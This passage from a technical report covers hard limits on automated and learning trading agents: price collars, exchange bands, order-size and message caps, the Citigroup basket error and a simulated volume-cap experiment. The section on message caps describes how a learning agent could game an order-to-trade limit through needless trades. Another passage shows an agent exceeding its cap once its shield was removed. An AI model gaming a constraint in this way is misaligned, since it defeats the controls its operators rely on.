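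Orders that reduce a position should have a wider collar than other orders. If an agent holds 400 shares and the price is falling quickly, a block on selling leaves the firm with a growing loss. Selling may be even harder if other firms' limits are tightening at the same time. The firm could double the collar's width for these orders and cap their size at the current holding. It should not remove the collar completely, because selling at any price can deepen the fall. The inventory record must be accurate, or an order that seems to close a position may open a new one.

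### Limit Up-Limit Down

US exchanges apply their own collars to individual stocks. They developed the system, called Limit Up-Limit Down, after the flash crash of May 6, 2010. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the current widths:

| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3.00 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3.00 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less |

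Tier 1 contains S&P 500 and Russell 1000 stocks and the more heavily traded exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds. Tier 2 contains nearly all other listed stocks and funds. In the last 25 minutes of the trading day, the widths double for everything in Tier 1 and for Tier 2 stocks priced up to $3. For leveraged products, which multiply the daily movement of an index or a stock, the width is the Tier 2 figure times the leverage, according to NYSE.

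The reference is the average trade price over the past five minutes. It stays in place for at least 30 seconds and changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1%. For example, a Tier 1 stock with a reference of $25 has bands at $23.75 and $26.25. If the price jumps to $26 and trades continue at an even pace, the average takes 75 seconds to reach $25.25. The bands then move to $23.99 and $26.51. The bands follow the price, but their percentage width does not change with volatility.

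If the best bid reaches the upper band or the best ask reaches the lower band, the stock enters a limit state. Traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel the orders at the band. If they don't, trading in the stock stops for five minutes.

In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, or about one pause for every nine limit states, so the 15-second wait seems to have avoided many halts. About 65% of the pauses were in ordinary Tier 2 shares priced at $3 or more, which made up 41% of all symbols. This is probably in part because ordinary Tier 2 shares were almost three times as volatile as those in Tier 1, while their bands above $3 are only twice as wide. The committee saw no need to change the widths, but it did not report how many pauses were useful and how many were needless.

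Some days provide clearer evidence of needless halts. Trading was halted 1,278 times on August 24, 2015, about 30 times the daily average for 2025. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that a preliminary SEC study attributed some of the volatility to trading rules and opening procedures.

On June 3, 2024, incorrect price bands helped cause the kind of disorder that collars are supposed to prevent. The operator of the system that publishes the bands said a new software release might have been the cause, according to an update quoted by The Stack. A NYSE statement in FTF News said the problem led to halts in up to 40 symbols, and staff had to work out which halts were erroneous. Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares stopped trading for nearly two hours. *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024* (Galik, 2024) describes wild price movements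 when trading resumed.

Even correct limits may only delay a price change. Janardanan et al. studied daily price limits in futures markets and found that, on average, prices rose by another 0.40% to 0.62% the day after hitting an upper limit and fell by another 0.38% to 0.63% the day after hitting a lower limit. This suggests that the limits had held back genuine price changes. *Reconsidering Price Limit Effectiveness*, however, concludes that price limits can help markets find the right price and reduce temporary volatility.

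A firm's own collar blocks only that firm's orders, so neither result applies to it directly. But they suggest a way to judge blocked orders afterwards. A block was probably a mistake if the market price moved past the collar and stayed there, but it probably saved money if the price soon came back.

Overnight trading makes stale reference prices a bigger problem, because companies often publish news after the market closes. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved separate price bands for trading between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., with an expected start date of December 6, 2026. Their two reference prices are the official closing price and the last sale price of a standard-sized lot as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower of these prices, and the upper band is 20% above the higher one.

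Suppose a stock closes at $100 and falls to $80 by 7:45 p.m. after bad news. Bands based only on the close would run from $80 to $120, so the price could not fall further. With both references, the bands run from $64 to $120. This still allows someone to pay $120 for an $80 stock, so a firm that trades overnight needs a tighter collar of its own. Stocks that close at $1 or more also have a minimum width of $3 in each direction, which gives a $5 stock bands of $2 and $8. Hitting an overnight band does not cause an automatic pause, although the listing exchange may halt trading.

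### Three kinds of size limit

A firm can limit an order by number of shares, by value or by share of normal trading volume. If $Q$ is the maximum number of shares, $V$ the maximum value, $p$ the price, $A$ the average daily volume and $\alpha$ the maximum fraction of that volume, an order of size $q$ must satisfy

$$q \le \min\left(Q,\ \frac{V}{p},\ \alpha A\right)$$

The table shows the result for three stocks with limits of 5,000 shares, $200,000 and 1% of average daily volume.

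| Price | Average daily volume | Share limit | Value limit, in shares | Volume limit, in shares | Largest order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 5,000,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| $100 | 2,000,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| $4 | 80,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 800 | 800 |

The value limit restricts how much money the firm puts at risk, while the volume limit restricts how far the order is likely to move the price. The share limit is cruder, but it still works when price and volume data are missing. Fewer people trade on holidays, so a limit based on average volume may need to be lower on those days.

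An agent can also send many acceptable orders at once. A firm that trades baskets of stocks therefore needs a limit on the total:

$$\sum_i q_i\,p_i \le V_{\text{basket}}$$

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The trader entered 58 million as the number of index units instead of the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces what happened next:

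| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Sale the trader intended | $58 million |
| Basket the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the electronic trading system | $7 billion |
| Sent to the execution algorithm | $189 billion |
| Suspended during execution | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm was set to spread the sales over the rest of the day, which limited how much it sold in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the order. Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

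The hard blocks at order entry stopped any order for one stock above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The value limit was about 12,000 times the average order in the intended basket, which was about $166,000. Even the average order in the mistaken basket, about $1.3 billion, was below that limit. Citigroup later lowered the value limit to $250 million.

The main omission in London was a hard block on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion on the day of the error. The FCA found that such a block in London would have stopped every order. Any limit between $58 million and $444 billion would have worked, so having the block mattered far more than its exact value. A volume limit would also have stopped the basket. Citigroup had a hard block at 95% of average daily volume, but applied it only to orders that bypassed its execution algorithms.

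The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, a UK bank regulator, describes how missing data made the error harder to notice. The system had no current price for the index and used −1 instead, so the field that the trader checked showed −58 million, which looked right. A soft block for baskets above $100 million warned only that the basket's value was unavailable. This warning was at the bottom of a list of 711 messages, of which the trader could see 18 without scrolling. If a value limit has no valid price, the system should reject the order.

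Citigroup also had a control that suspended trading in a stock when its price moved too far from its price when the order arrived. In March 2020, staff widened this limit from 5% to 15% because of early COVID volatility. Nobody reviewed the change until after the error more than two years later. During the error, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA concluded that a 5% limit would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold.

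The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority's case also covered other failings. For example, traders on another desk changed a limit on quote size about 985 times in about a year without the required approval, and 31 of the changes raised the limit.

### Calibrating limits for a learning agent

ESMA lets each firm choose its own method for setting limits, but expects it to document its reasons with quantitative data. The method should take account of the type of trading, the instruments and venues, the firm's risk tolerance, and current prices, liquidity and volatility. It should also cover the possible effect of the full range of signals the trading system may act on. ESMA specifically mentions signals from reinforcement learning and other AI methods, which a conventional algorithm may turn into orders without human intervention.

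A learning agent's past orders don't fully show this range. The policy may have sent nothing larger than 300 shares only because it has never encountered the conditions in which it would send 5,000. The designer can find the largest order the policy can produce, then run the policy on unusual market conditions to see when it would produce an order that large.

The firm should not set the size limit from the agent's behavior alone. If it set the limit so that 99.9% of the agent's proposed orders pass, the limit would rise automatically when retraining makes the agent propose larger orders. If orders are blocked more often after retraining, the firm should review why, because the problem may be the agent rather than the limit.

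ESMA expects firms to recalibrate often enough to keep up with changes in these inputs, including the signals, and to record how often each control blocks an order. If a control never blocks an order, the agent may be behaving well or the limit may be too loose. Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* recommends treating the controls as risk models, with regular tests on past trading data and formal approval of the chosen values.

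ESMA suggests, as good practice, that firms measure the market impact of their orders during the day and update their controls accordingly. This should normally tighten the collar when the agent is moving the price, whereas a simple volatility formula would widen it. Risk managers can approve the formula, floor and ceiling in advance instead of approving every automatic change.

### Balancing false blocks against losses

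A firm can start with the largest loss it is willing to let through. If a mistaken order of value $V$ trades at the edge of a collar of width $w$, and the price then returns to the reference, the firm loses about $V \times w$. If $n$ such orders can pass before another control stops the agent, the loss is about

$$\text{loss} = n\,V\,w$$

With a maximum order value of $200,000, a collar of 0.5% and 20 orders, the possible loss is $20,000. If the reference price could also be wrong by 2%, the effective collar width is 2.5% and the possible loss is $100,000. This calculation leaves out losses from market moves before the firm can close the position, so the firm also needs a limit on its total position.

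Next, the firm collects legitimate orders, meaning those the agent ought to be able to send, from past trading and from simulations of volatile days. It can then compare pairs of limits that allow the same loss. In this invented example, each pair allows a loss of $1,000 per order, and the counts are out of 100,000 legitimate orders.

| Collar width | Maximum order value | Blocked by collar | Blocked by size limit | Total |
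|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $200,000 | 900 | 10 | 910 |
| 1% | $100,000 | 60 | 120 | 180 |
| 2% | $50,000 | 5 | 2,400 | 2,405 |

The middle pair is best if every false block costs the same. Blocking an order that closes a position usually costs more, so the firm should give those blocks more weight. If 180 false blocks are still too many, the firm can accept a larger loss or stop the agent after fewer orders. Stopping it after 10 orders instead of 20 would let the firm double the maximum order value without increasing the total loss.

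If a test of 100,000 independent orders produces no false blocks, the true rate of false blocks could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, at a 95% confidence level. Orders from the same market crash are not independent, so a test that includes only one crash provides much less assurance than the same number of independent orders would.

The firm should also test its limits against typical mistakes. A $100,000 limit blocks a $50,000 order entered with an extra zero, but not a $5,000 order with the same error. A soft block based on the agent's usual order size could alert staff to the smaller mistake. If staff widen a limit during a crisis, the change should expire on a set date unless risk managers renew it.

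## Capping messages and cancellations

An agent can keep every order within its price collar and size limit and still send too many orders. Some message caps limit the number of messages, like the maximum message limits in RTS 6. Others limit the order-to-trade ratio, the ratio of orders a firm sends to trades it makes. Exchanges use these caps to protect their systems from overload. Some regulators have also hoped the caps would discourage orders that nobody intends to trade.

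### The EU formula

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/566* (2017), known as RTS 9, tells trading venues how to calculate the ratio. At least once per trading session, a venue must do this for every member and every instrument, by number and by volume:

$$\text{ratio by number} = \frac{\text{number of orders}}{\text{number of transactions}} - 1$$

$$\text{ratio by volume} = \frac{\text{volume of orders}}{\text{volume of transactions}} - 1$$

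A member that sends 1,000 orders and makes 50 trades has a ratio by number of 1,000 / 50 − 1 = 19. The member breaches the venue's limit if either ratio is too high.

"Order" has a wide meaning here, because changes and cancellations count too:

| Message | Orders counted |
|---|---|
| New limit order | 1 |
| Cancelling a limit order | 1 |
| Changing a limit order | 2 |
| New two-sided quote | 2 |
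| Cancelling a two-sided quote | 2 |
| Changing a two-sided quote | 4 |

Changing an order counts as two orders because it amounts to a cancellation and a new order. A market maker can reach 1,000 orders by changing both sides of its quote 250 times. A pegged order counts once, however often the exchange reprices it. Venues also don't count cancellations that follow an auction, a lost connection or the use of a kill switch.

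If all the orders and trades in the first example are for 100 shares, the ratio by volume is also 19. If the member then adds one order for 30,000 shares and cancels it, the ratio by number rises only to 1,002 / 50 − 1 = 19.04. The ratio by volume rises to 160,000 / 5,000 − 1 = 31 if the venue also counts the volume of the cancellation.

EU law requires exchanges to have systems that limit the ratio, but RTS 9 sets no maximum, and each venue chooses its own figure. ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021) found limits by number ranging from 50 to 5,000 for ordinary members and from 10,000 to 5 million for market makers. Most venues recorded few or no breaches in 2019.

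Venues also decide what happens after a breach. Most respondents to ESMA's consultation thought the current consequences were appropriate but did not specify them. ESMA proposed common maximums for each type of asset but dropped the idea after most respondents objected. It still expects venues to be able to show that their limits reduce the number of unexecuted orders, which would be difficult for a limit of 5 million. The UK has kept its own version of the rule, according to the FCA's *MiFID RTS 9*.

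### India's charges and trading bans

India's National Stock Exchange (NSE) charges members whose algorithmic orders exceed 50 per trade on a given day. Under its *High Order to Trade Ratio (OTR)* (2020), the charge for each order above that level rises in steps from 2 paise to 25 paise (a rupee is 100 paise). For example, a member with 80,000 counted orders and 200 trades has a ratio of 400. It pays nothing for the first 10,000 orders, 2 paise each for the next 40,000 and 10 paise each for the last 30,000, or 3,800 rupees in total.

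A member that reaches 2,000 orders per trade on three days out of thirty cannot place orders for the first 15 minutes of the next trading day. In derivatives, it can still send orders that reduce its risk. A member with more than ten penalties in thirty days loses an hour of trading for its own account.

NSE does not count orders within 0.75% of the last traded price in the order-to-trade ratio. SEBI's *Revision of Order-to-Trade Ratio (OTR) framework* (2026), a circular from India's market regulator, widened this band for equity options to 40% of the option's last price or 20 rupees, whichever is more, from April 6, 2026. For an option that last traded at 30 rupees, orders between 10 and 50 rupees are now exempt. SEBI also exempted the algorithmic orders of designated market makers. The charges did not change, according to *Revision of order to trade ratio framework* (2026), a summary of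 NSE's circular.

### Putting the cap in the agent's state

Suppose a venue's maximum ratio is $\rho$, and the agent has sent $N$ messages and made $K$ trades so far. It can send $m$ more messages and stay within the limit if

$$N + m \le (\rho + 1)K$$

If an agent meets this condition and then sends no more messages, it will still meet the condition at the end of the day, because more trades only improve the ratio. But $K$ is zero at the start of the day, so the condition would block the first order.

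The firm therefore has to allow some messages in advance, based on how many trades it expects. If the maximum ratio is 100 and the agent makes at least 40 trades on almost every day, the firm can allow 101 × 40 = 4,040 messages. If the agent sends all 4,040 on a day when it makes only 30 trades, its ratio will be about 134. The ratio also depends on whether other people trade with the agent, so a hard limit on messages cannot quite guarantee a limit on the ratio.

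Like a shield's memory, the number of messages left has to be part of what the policy observes, along with the time left in the day. The agent can then learn when to save messages. If $V(s,b)$ is the value of being in market state $s$ with $b$ messages left, changing a two-sided quote costs the agent

$$V(s,b) - V(s,b-4)$$

in lost opportunities later. If a change is worth 3 now and those four messages are worth 5 later, the agent should leave its quote alone.

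It is unclear whether anyone has published a learning agent trained under an order-to-trade cap. Spooner and Savani's market maker had no message budget, and neither does the much more detailed one in Cheridito and Weiss's *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The latter observes its inventory, the time and the queue position of each of its orders, but not how many messages it has sent, and its reward does not penalize them. It can reallocate its orders at every step. In one example, it cancels a bid, places another, halves an offer and adds a new one, which RTS 9 would count as five orders. Doing this every second for 8.5 hours would count as 153,000 orders, so an agent could hit a venue's cap that it had never encountered in training.

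### Three kinds of message budget

A firm can spread messages over the day in several ways. A daily budget is a fixed number that the agent can use at any time. A sliding window limits the messages sent in, say, the last ten minutes. A token bucket is an allowance that refills steadily up to a maximum, and each message uses one token. If the bucket refills at a rate $r$ and holds at most $C$ tokens, the agent can send at most

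$$C + rT$$

messages in any period of length $T$. The budgets in this table all allow an average of 40 messages a minute.

| Budget | What the agent must observe | Most messages in one minute |
|---|---|---|
| 20,400 in an 8.5-hour day | Messages and time left | 20,400 |
| 400 in any ten minutes | When it sent each recent message | 400 |
| 40 tokens a minute, up to 600 | Tokens left | 640 |

For example, a market maker starts trading at 9:00 with the daily budget. It changes its two-sided quote five times a minute, which uses 20 messages. At 10:30 the company publishes bad news, and the agent starts changing its quote twice a second, which uses 8 messages a second. At that rate, its remaining 18,600 messages last less than 39 minutes.

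The message budget runs out just before 11:09, when the agent is bidding for 400 shares at 99.95 and offering 400 at 100.05. The price then falls to 99.00. The agent can't lower or cancel its bid, so somebody sells it 400 shares at 99.95, leaving it with a paper loss of 380. It can't sell the shares at the lower price without sending another message. If the price is 98.00 at the 17:30 close, the loss is 780.

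With the token bucket, the agent would have used up its 600 saved tokens within about 80 seconds of the news, but could still have changed its quote every six seconds for the rest of the day. That is slow for a market maker, but much better than being stuck for over six hours. With the sliding window, the agent would have used its remaining allowance in 26 seconds, then managed only five changes a minute until 10:40, when the messages from the first burst began to drop out of the window.

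A token bucket is usually the best choice for a learning agent. It adds only one number to the state, and the agent never has to wait long before it can send more messages. The firm can combine it with a daily budget if the venue's limit applies to the whole day.

### A reserve for cancellations

The firm can prevent the loss in the example by keeping some messages back. Let $b$ be the messages left, $m$ the number an ordinary action would use, $L$ the number needed to cancel all the agent's orders after that action, and $c$ a small allowance for closing its position. The program allows the action only if

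$$b - m \ge L + c$$

Cancelling an order uses one message and lowers $L$ by one, while a complete fill lowers $L$ without using any. Fills therefore cannot leave the agent with too few messages to cancel all its orders. With $c = 10$, the market maker would have withdrawn its quote a second or two before its message budget ran out, leaving 10 messages to sell any shares it held. It would then have earned nothing for the rest of the day, so the reserve does not replace a sensible budget.

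Alternatively, the firm could exempt cancellations from its own cap, since Nandi and colleagues' gates always let them through. But the venue still counts ordinary cancellations, so the firm could then breach the venue's limit. A faulty agent might also send the same cancellation thousands of times. Allowing one cancellation per live order, with a few retries, should be enough.

### Trading needlessly and quoting less

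An agent can lower its message-to-trade ratio by trading more, whether or not the trades make sense. With a maximum ratio of 100, each trade allows 101 messages. If the spread is 0.10, buying a single share at the ask costs about 0.05 more than the mid-price. The trade itself uses one message, so the agent gets 100 more for five cents plus fees. A learning agent that needs messages has a strong incentive to learn this. Two agents of the same firm could get the extra messages for even less by trading with each other, unless the firm blocks self-trades.

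A minimum trade size and a limit on the ratio by volume both make this trick more expensive. A firm setting its own cap can remove the incentive completely by fixing the number of messages in advance instead of increasing it after each trade.

The agent can also improve its ratio by quoting less. It might quote at fewer price levels or trade fewer stocks. It might also widen its spread, because a quote further from the mid-price needs updating less often. This may be the right decision for the agent, but it leaves other traders with less to trade against. Researchers could measure the size of this effect when Milan, Oslo and Canada introduced message fees in 2012.

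### Milan, Oslo and Canada

From April 2, 2012, the Milan exchange charged its members €0.01 for each order above 100 per trade, calculated daily. The charge rose to €0.02 above 500 and €0.025 above 1,000, with a maximum of €1,000 a day per firm. Friederich and Payne (2015), in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, paired 51 Italian stocks with similar stocks from five other European countries and compared how each group changed from the two months before the fee to the two months after it.

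Relative to the other stocks, the quantity on offer in the Italian stocks fell by about 20% at the best prices and 30% over the best five price levels. The price impact of trades rose by about 45%. Spreads did not change significantly. Friederich and Payne also found that the total quantity available at the best prices fell across all the venues that traded these stocks, so the orders had not simply moved elsewhere.

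Only about three of some 90 members had consistently exceeded the threshold, according to research by the Italian regulator that Friederich and Payne cite. After the fee began, the average daily ratio fell to 10 or less, from between 30 and 200, and the fee raised almost no money. Friederich and Payne suspect that the firms were more worried about annoying the regulator than about paying €1,000 a day.

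However, Capelle-Blancard (2015) studied the same market from 2011 to 2013 in *Curbing the Growth of Stock Trading?* and concluded that neither the Italian fee nor a later transaction tax had a meaningful impact.

Oslo's fee, which began in September 2012, was 0.05 kroner for each message beyond 70 per trade, calculated monthly. The exchange did not count orders that stayed unchanged for more than a second, or changes that improved an order's price or size. It also ignored trades worth less than 500 kroner, so buying a single share would rarely have reduced the fee.

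Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2017), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, found that traders responded to the fee. Where a trader had sent more than 50 messages per trade in a stock in May, that ratio was on average 36% lower in September. But spreads, volatility and the quantity on offer did not worsen significantly in the stocks the fee was most likely to affect, compared with other Oslo stocks. This comparison covers only one month before the fee and one month after, so it could have missed a small effect. Oslo also shortened its trading day by an hour that September, which makes simple comparisons over time less reliable.

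Canada's regulator began charging for every message on April 1, 2012, to recover the cost of market surveillance. Firms did not know the fee per message at first, according to an abstract in the Tinbergen Institute's *Erasmus Finance Seminars* (2013). Malinova, Park and Riordan, in *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, found that trades, quotes and cancellations fell by 30%, mainly because high-frequency market makers sent fewer orders. Spreads rose by 13%, and retail investors paid 9% more in effective spreads, which measure how far a trade's price is from the mid-price. Institutions that traded immediately at the available prices saw their implementation shortfall rise by almost 29%. This is the gap between the price when they decided to trade and the average price they obtained.

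The exact figures for Canada are uncertain. A 2013 draft by Malinova and colleagues put the rise in spreads at 9% and found no change in what retail traders paid for market orders. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) also found that high-frequency traders sent fewer messages after the change, but put the drop at about 20%.

The results most likely differed because the fees counted different things. Suppose the price rises and a market maker raises both its quotes. In Oslo, raising the bid did not count because it improved the quote. Raising the offer made it less attractive, but counted only if the offer had been in the book for less than a second. Milan had no such exemptions. Canada had no free allowance, so even a market maker with a low ratio paid more with each update.

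A failed American scheme also suggests that the exemptions mattered. In June 2012 the trading venue Direct Edge began penalizing firms that averaged more than 100 messages per trade over a month, and it dropped the scheme after three months. According to Friederich and Payne, the venue said the penalty had discouraged useful orders, such as quotes at several price levels in less active securities. Direct Edge calculated its ratio monthly, like Oslo, so a longer period was apparently not enough to protect market makers. But the fees differed in several ways, and none of the studies can separate their effects.

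A firm that wants its agents to send fewer wasteful messages could copy Oslo's exemptions. But a cap meant to stop a faulty agent from flooding the exchange should count every message, because the agent might send thousands of price improvements.

### The cap as a defense against manipulation

The Italian regulator supported its country's fee partly because it thought sudden cancellations misled other traders about the depth of the order book. But honest market makers also cancel many orders. Friederich and Payne cite a study of Nasdaq OMX data in which market making accounted for over 80% of the orders from high-frequency traders. Market makers also had higher order-to-trade ratios than other high-frequency traders.

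A spoofer can have a very low ratio. The spoofer in the earlier example sends three messages (a small bid, a false offer of 300 units and its cancellation) and makes one trade, for a ratio of 2. Layering the false orders over three price levels takes seven messages and gives a ratio of 6. A market maker that uses all 20,400 of its daily messages and makes 200 trades has a ratio of 101, so any limit low enough to stop the spoofer would also stop the market maker.

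The ratio by volume is better at detecting large false orders, but it can still be lower for a spoofer than for a market maker. If the spoofer's genuine bid is for 10 units, its ratio by volume is (10 + 300 + 300) / 10 − 1 = 60. The market maker's is still 101 if all its orders and trades are the same size. The spoofer's ratio would rise to 600 if it offered 3,000 units instead of 300, but it could lower that by making some ordinary trades in the same session.

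Exemptions for useful orders can also cover false ones. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that spoofers would risk paying Oslo's fee, but a spoofer could avoid it by leaving each false order in the book for two seconds. In India, if the last trade was at 100.50, the false offer at 101.00 does not count because it is within 0.75% of that price. NSE has a separate surveillance rule for order spoofing. It also sends its members daily details of clients it classes as "persistent noise creators", who place excessive orders and then change or cancel them.

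After the fee took effect in Milan, each trade moved the price further than before. This suggests that most of the orders the fee removed were genuine, because removing mainly deceptive orders should not have made it harder to buy and sell.

A message cap is more useful against quote stuffing, in which a trader floods the market with orders and cancellations to slow other traders down or hide what it is doing. Quote stuffing requires many messages, so capping their number limits it directly, whatever the trader intends.

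## Measuring what the limits cost in performance

A hard limit costs a firm money when it blocks profitable orders and saves money when it blocks unprofitable ones. The firm can estimate the net effect by comparing agents that trade with and without the limit, but the estimate depends heavily on how it trains them.

### Three agents on the same market paths

A fair comparison needs three agents. The costs in this invented example are in basis points of the value traded.

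| Agent | Training | Trading | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | No limit | No limit | 2.0 |
| Retrofitted | No limit | Limit | 2.6 |
| Adapted | Limit | Limit | 2.2 |

The limit costs 0.2 basis points, the difference between the adapted agent and the free one. A firm that tested only the free and retrofitted agents would put the cost at 0.6. The extra 0.4 comes from imposing the limit on an agent trained without it, and retraining would recover that amount. The free agent must also train without any penalty for breaking the limit, or it will learn to comply partially.

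Corti, Daluiso and Pallavicini (2026), in *Optimal strategy and deep hedging for share repurchase programs*, describe a case in which a strategy designed without a cap may be impossible to carry out. A bank buys back shares on a company's behalf and also trades the same shares to hedge its own risk. If it buys $b_n$ shares for the company on day $n$ and changes its hedge from $h_{n-1}$ to $h_n$ shares, the two together must stay within a cap based on the day's market volume:

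$$b_n + |h_n - h_{n-1}| \le \overline{\nu}_n^h$$

A hedge calculated without the cap may require more trading than the cap allows. Corti and colleagues therefore included the cap in training and had the policy choose the purchases and the hedge together. They report that this joint approach improved performance substantially. A policy trained this way can learn to adjust its hedge early, whereas training without the cap and adding it afterward gives no incentive to learn this.

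The agents should also trade on the same market paths, either the same historical days or the same random seeds in a simulator. Suppose each agent's daily cost has a standard deviation of 2 basis points, mostly because some days are harder than others. If the agents trade on separate days, the difference between their costs has a standard deviation of 2.8 basis points. If they trade on the same days and their costs have a correlation of 0.95, that standard deviation falls to 0.63 basis points, and the firm needs a twentieth as many days for the same precision. In a simulator where other traders react to the agents' orders, the paths diverge once the agents send different orders, but sharing the starting conditions still removes some of the noise.

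Mean returns can be misleading. *LiveOption* (2026), a test of language models that trade options, measured the effect of withholding information about the models' own positions. On options that expire the same day, the mean return rose for all three models because of a few extreme results, while the median fell for all three. None of the changes in return was statistically significant, but the average maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak, rose from 4.4% to 12.4%.

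A firm should therefore compare the variance and the worst days as well. A common measure of tail loss is expected shortfall, or CVaR, which is the average loss over the worst 5% of days. With 100 test days, that average uses only five days.

Training also involves chance. In *PPO-HRAP*, Duong and Huynh (2026) trained agents to trade a US stock index fund. Their method had the best Sharpe ratio in a single run. Averaged over five runs, an agent trained only on profit had a better Sharpe ratio and a smaller drawdown than their method, but earned less. When each agent is trained only once, a difference in performance may reflect the random seeds more than the limit.

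### A 10% volume cap in a simulated market

*Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits* (Borjigin and He, 2025) reports the most direct experiment on an execution agent. Borjigin and He used the ABIDES simulator to create two exchanges trading the same stock, with two market makers, 1,000 random traders, 100 traders who judged the stock's value and ten who followed trends.

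The agent had to sell 100,000 shares in a 390-minute day. Each minute, it chose how many shares to sell on each exchange and the lowest price it would accept. A shield reduced any order above 10% of the exchange's estimated volume for that minute and raised any price too far below the market. The shield worked by projection, which can itself distort what an agent learns. The agent trained on 4,000 simulated days and received a small penalty for each order the shield corrected.

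Borjigin and He then ran this agent and four alternatives on 100 new days. Two of the alternatives were a learning agent without the shield and a strategy that sold everything immediately. The other two were standard execution schedules: TWAP, which sells at a constant pace, and VWAP, which sells in proportion to expected volume. The table shows implementation shortfall as a positive cost in basis points.

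| Strategy | Average cost | Standard deviation | Largest share of a minute's volume | Breaches a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent with shield | 2.15 | 1.8 | 9.8% | 0 |
| Learning agent without shield | 2.05 | 2.5 | 15.3% | 1.7 |
| VWAP | 2.45 | 1.6 | 10.0% | 0 |
| TWAP | 2.80 | 1.1 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Immediate sale | 5.50 | 4.5 | About 100% | 0 |

The shielded agent cost 0.10 basis points more than the unshielded one. At $100 a share, the order would be worth $10 million and the difference would be $100.

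The shielded agent's results also varied less from day to day. If costs followed a normal distribution, the average over the worst 5% of days would be 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, or 5.9 basis points with the shield and 7.2 without it. The firm would then pay 0.10 basis points more on average to save about 1.3 on the worst days. Borjigin and He report that the shielded agent had smaller tail losses, but give no figures.

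The cap was rarely binding in this market. The unshielded agent broke a limit 1.7 times in 390 decisions, so the shield would have changed fewer than one decision in 200.

To make the cap matter more, Borjigin and He removed half of the market makers and random traders. The shielded agent's cost rose to about 3.1 basis points, compared with about 3.0 for the unshielded agent and about 3.5 for TWAP. The average gap between the two learning agents was still about 0.1 basis points. The unshielded agent often took 15% to 20% of the volume, and its results varied much more because its large sales sometimes pushed the price down temporarily.

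They also varied the cap:

| Cap, as a share of market volume | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in basis points | 3.5 | 2.15 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.85 |

Loosening the cap from 5% to 10% saved 1.35 basis points, while loosening it from 10% to 50% saved only another 0.30. A firm can use a curve like this to find the point where tightening the cap becomes expensive.

In another test, the shield was switched off partway through the day. Trading volume then jumped on one exchange, and the agent sold about 20% of that minute's volume, at slightly better prices than it would otherwise have received. An agent that kept its shield in the same situation stopped at the 10% cap. The penalties in training had not taught the agent to stay within the cap without the shield, so the firm was relying on the shield to enforce it.

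### Why the true cost could be higher

The difference of 0.10 basis points was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.3), and Borjigin and He conclude that the cost of compliance was negligible. But the result could also mean that the test covered too few days to detect a cost. The 95% confidence interval implied by the p-value runs from about −0.09 to 0.29 basis points, so the shield could have done anything from saving a little money to raising the agent's costs by 14%. They would have needed about 720 days to have an 80% chance of detecting a true cost of 0.10 basis points.

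The printed confidence intervals are narrower than the standard deviations imply. They are ±0.10 for the shielded agent and ±0.09 for the unshielded one, but standard deviations of 1.8 and 2.5 over 100 days give about ±0.36 and ±0.50.

The unshielded agent is also not a free agent in the sense above, because Borjigin and He trained it with penalties for breaking the limits. The sweep suggests that these penalties affected its performance, since it paid 2.05 basis points while the shielded agent with a 50% cap paid only 1.85. Measured against 1.85, the 10% cap costs 0.30 basis points, three times the headline figure. This estimate is also uncertain, because the paper does not report whether they retrained the agent for each cap. They did not test a retrofitted agent.

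The breach counts have problems too. The strategy that sold everything at once took about 100% of the volume but is recorded as never breaching a 10% cap. The shield enforces the cap against estimated volume, because nobody knows a minute's volume until the minute is over. If the estimate is 10,000 shares, the agent may sell 1,000. If only 4,000 shares then trade, the agent has taken 25% of the actual volume without breaking the rule as the program checks it.

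All these results come from one simulator, in which the stock's underlying value tends to return to a long-run average. The agent learned to trade more slowly when the price was falling and wait for a recovery. A volume cap also makes an agent wait, so it should reduce performance less in such a market than in one where the price keeps falling.

Even there, the agent lost its advantage over VWAP, a simpler method, when Borjigin and He increased the network delay from 50 to 500 milliseconds. The agent's cost rose to about 2.55 basis points, while VWAP's stayed at about 2.4. Borjigin and He nevertheless describe the agent as clearly ahead of the baselines in this test.

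The largest omission is a day when the agent cannot finish its order. Selling 100,000 shares under a 10% cap requires at least a million shares to trade that day. If only 800,000 trade, the agent is left with 20,000 shares. If the price then falls 1% overnight, the loss is 20 basis points of the whole order, more than nine times the agent's usual cost. Borjigin and He acknowledge this gap and suggest an emergency override with human approval. A test of any volume cap should include such days and value the unsold shares at the price the firm eventually gets for them.

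### The minimum cost of an inventory limit

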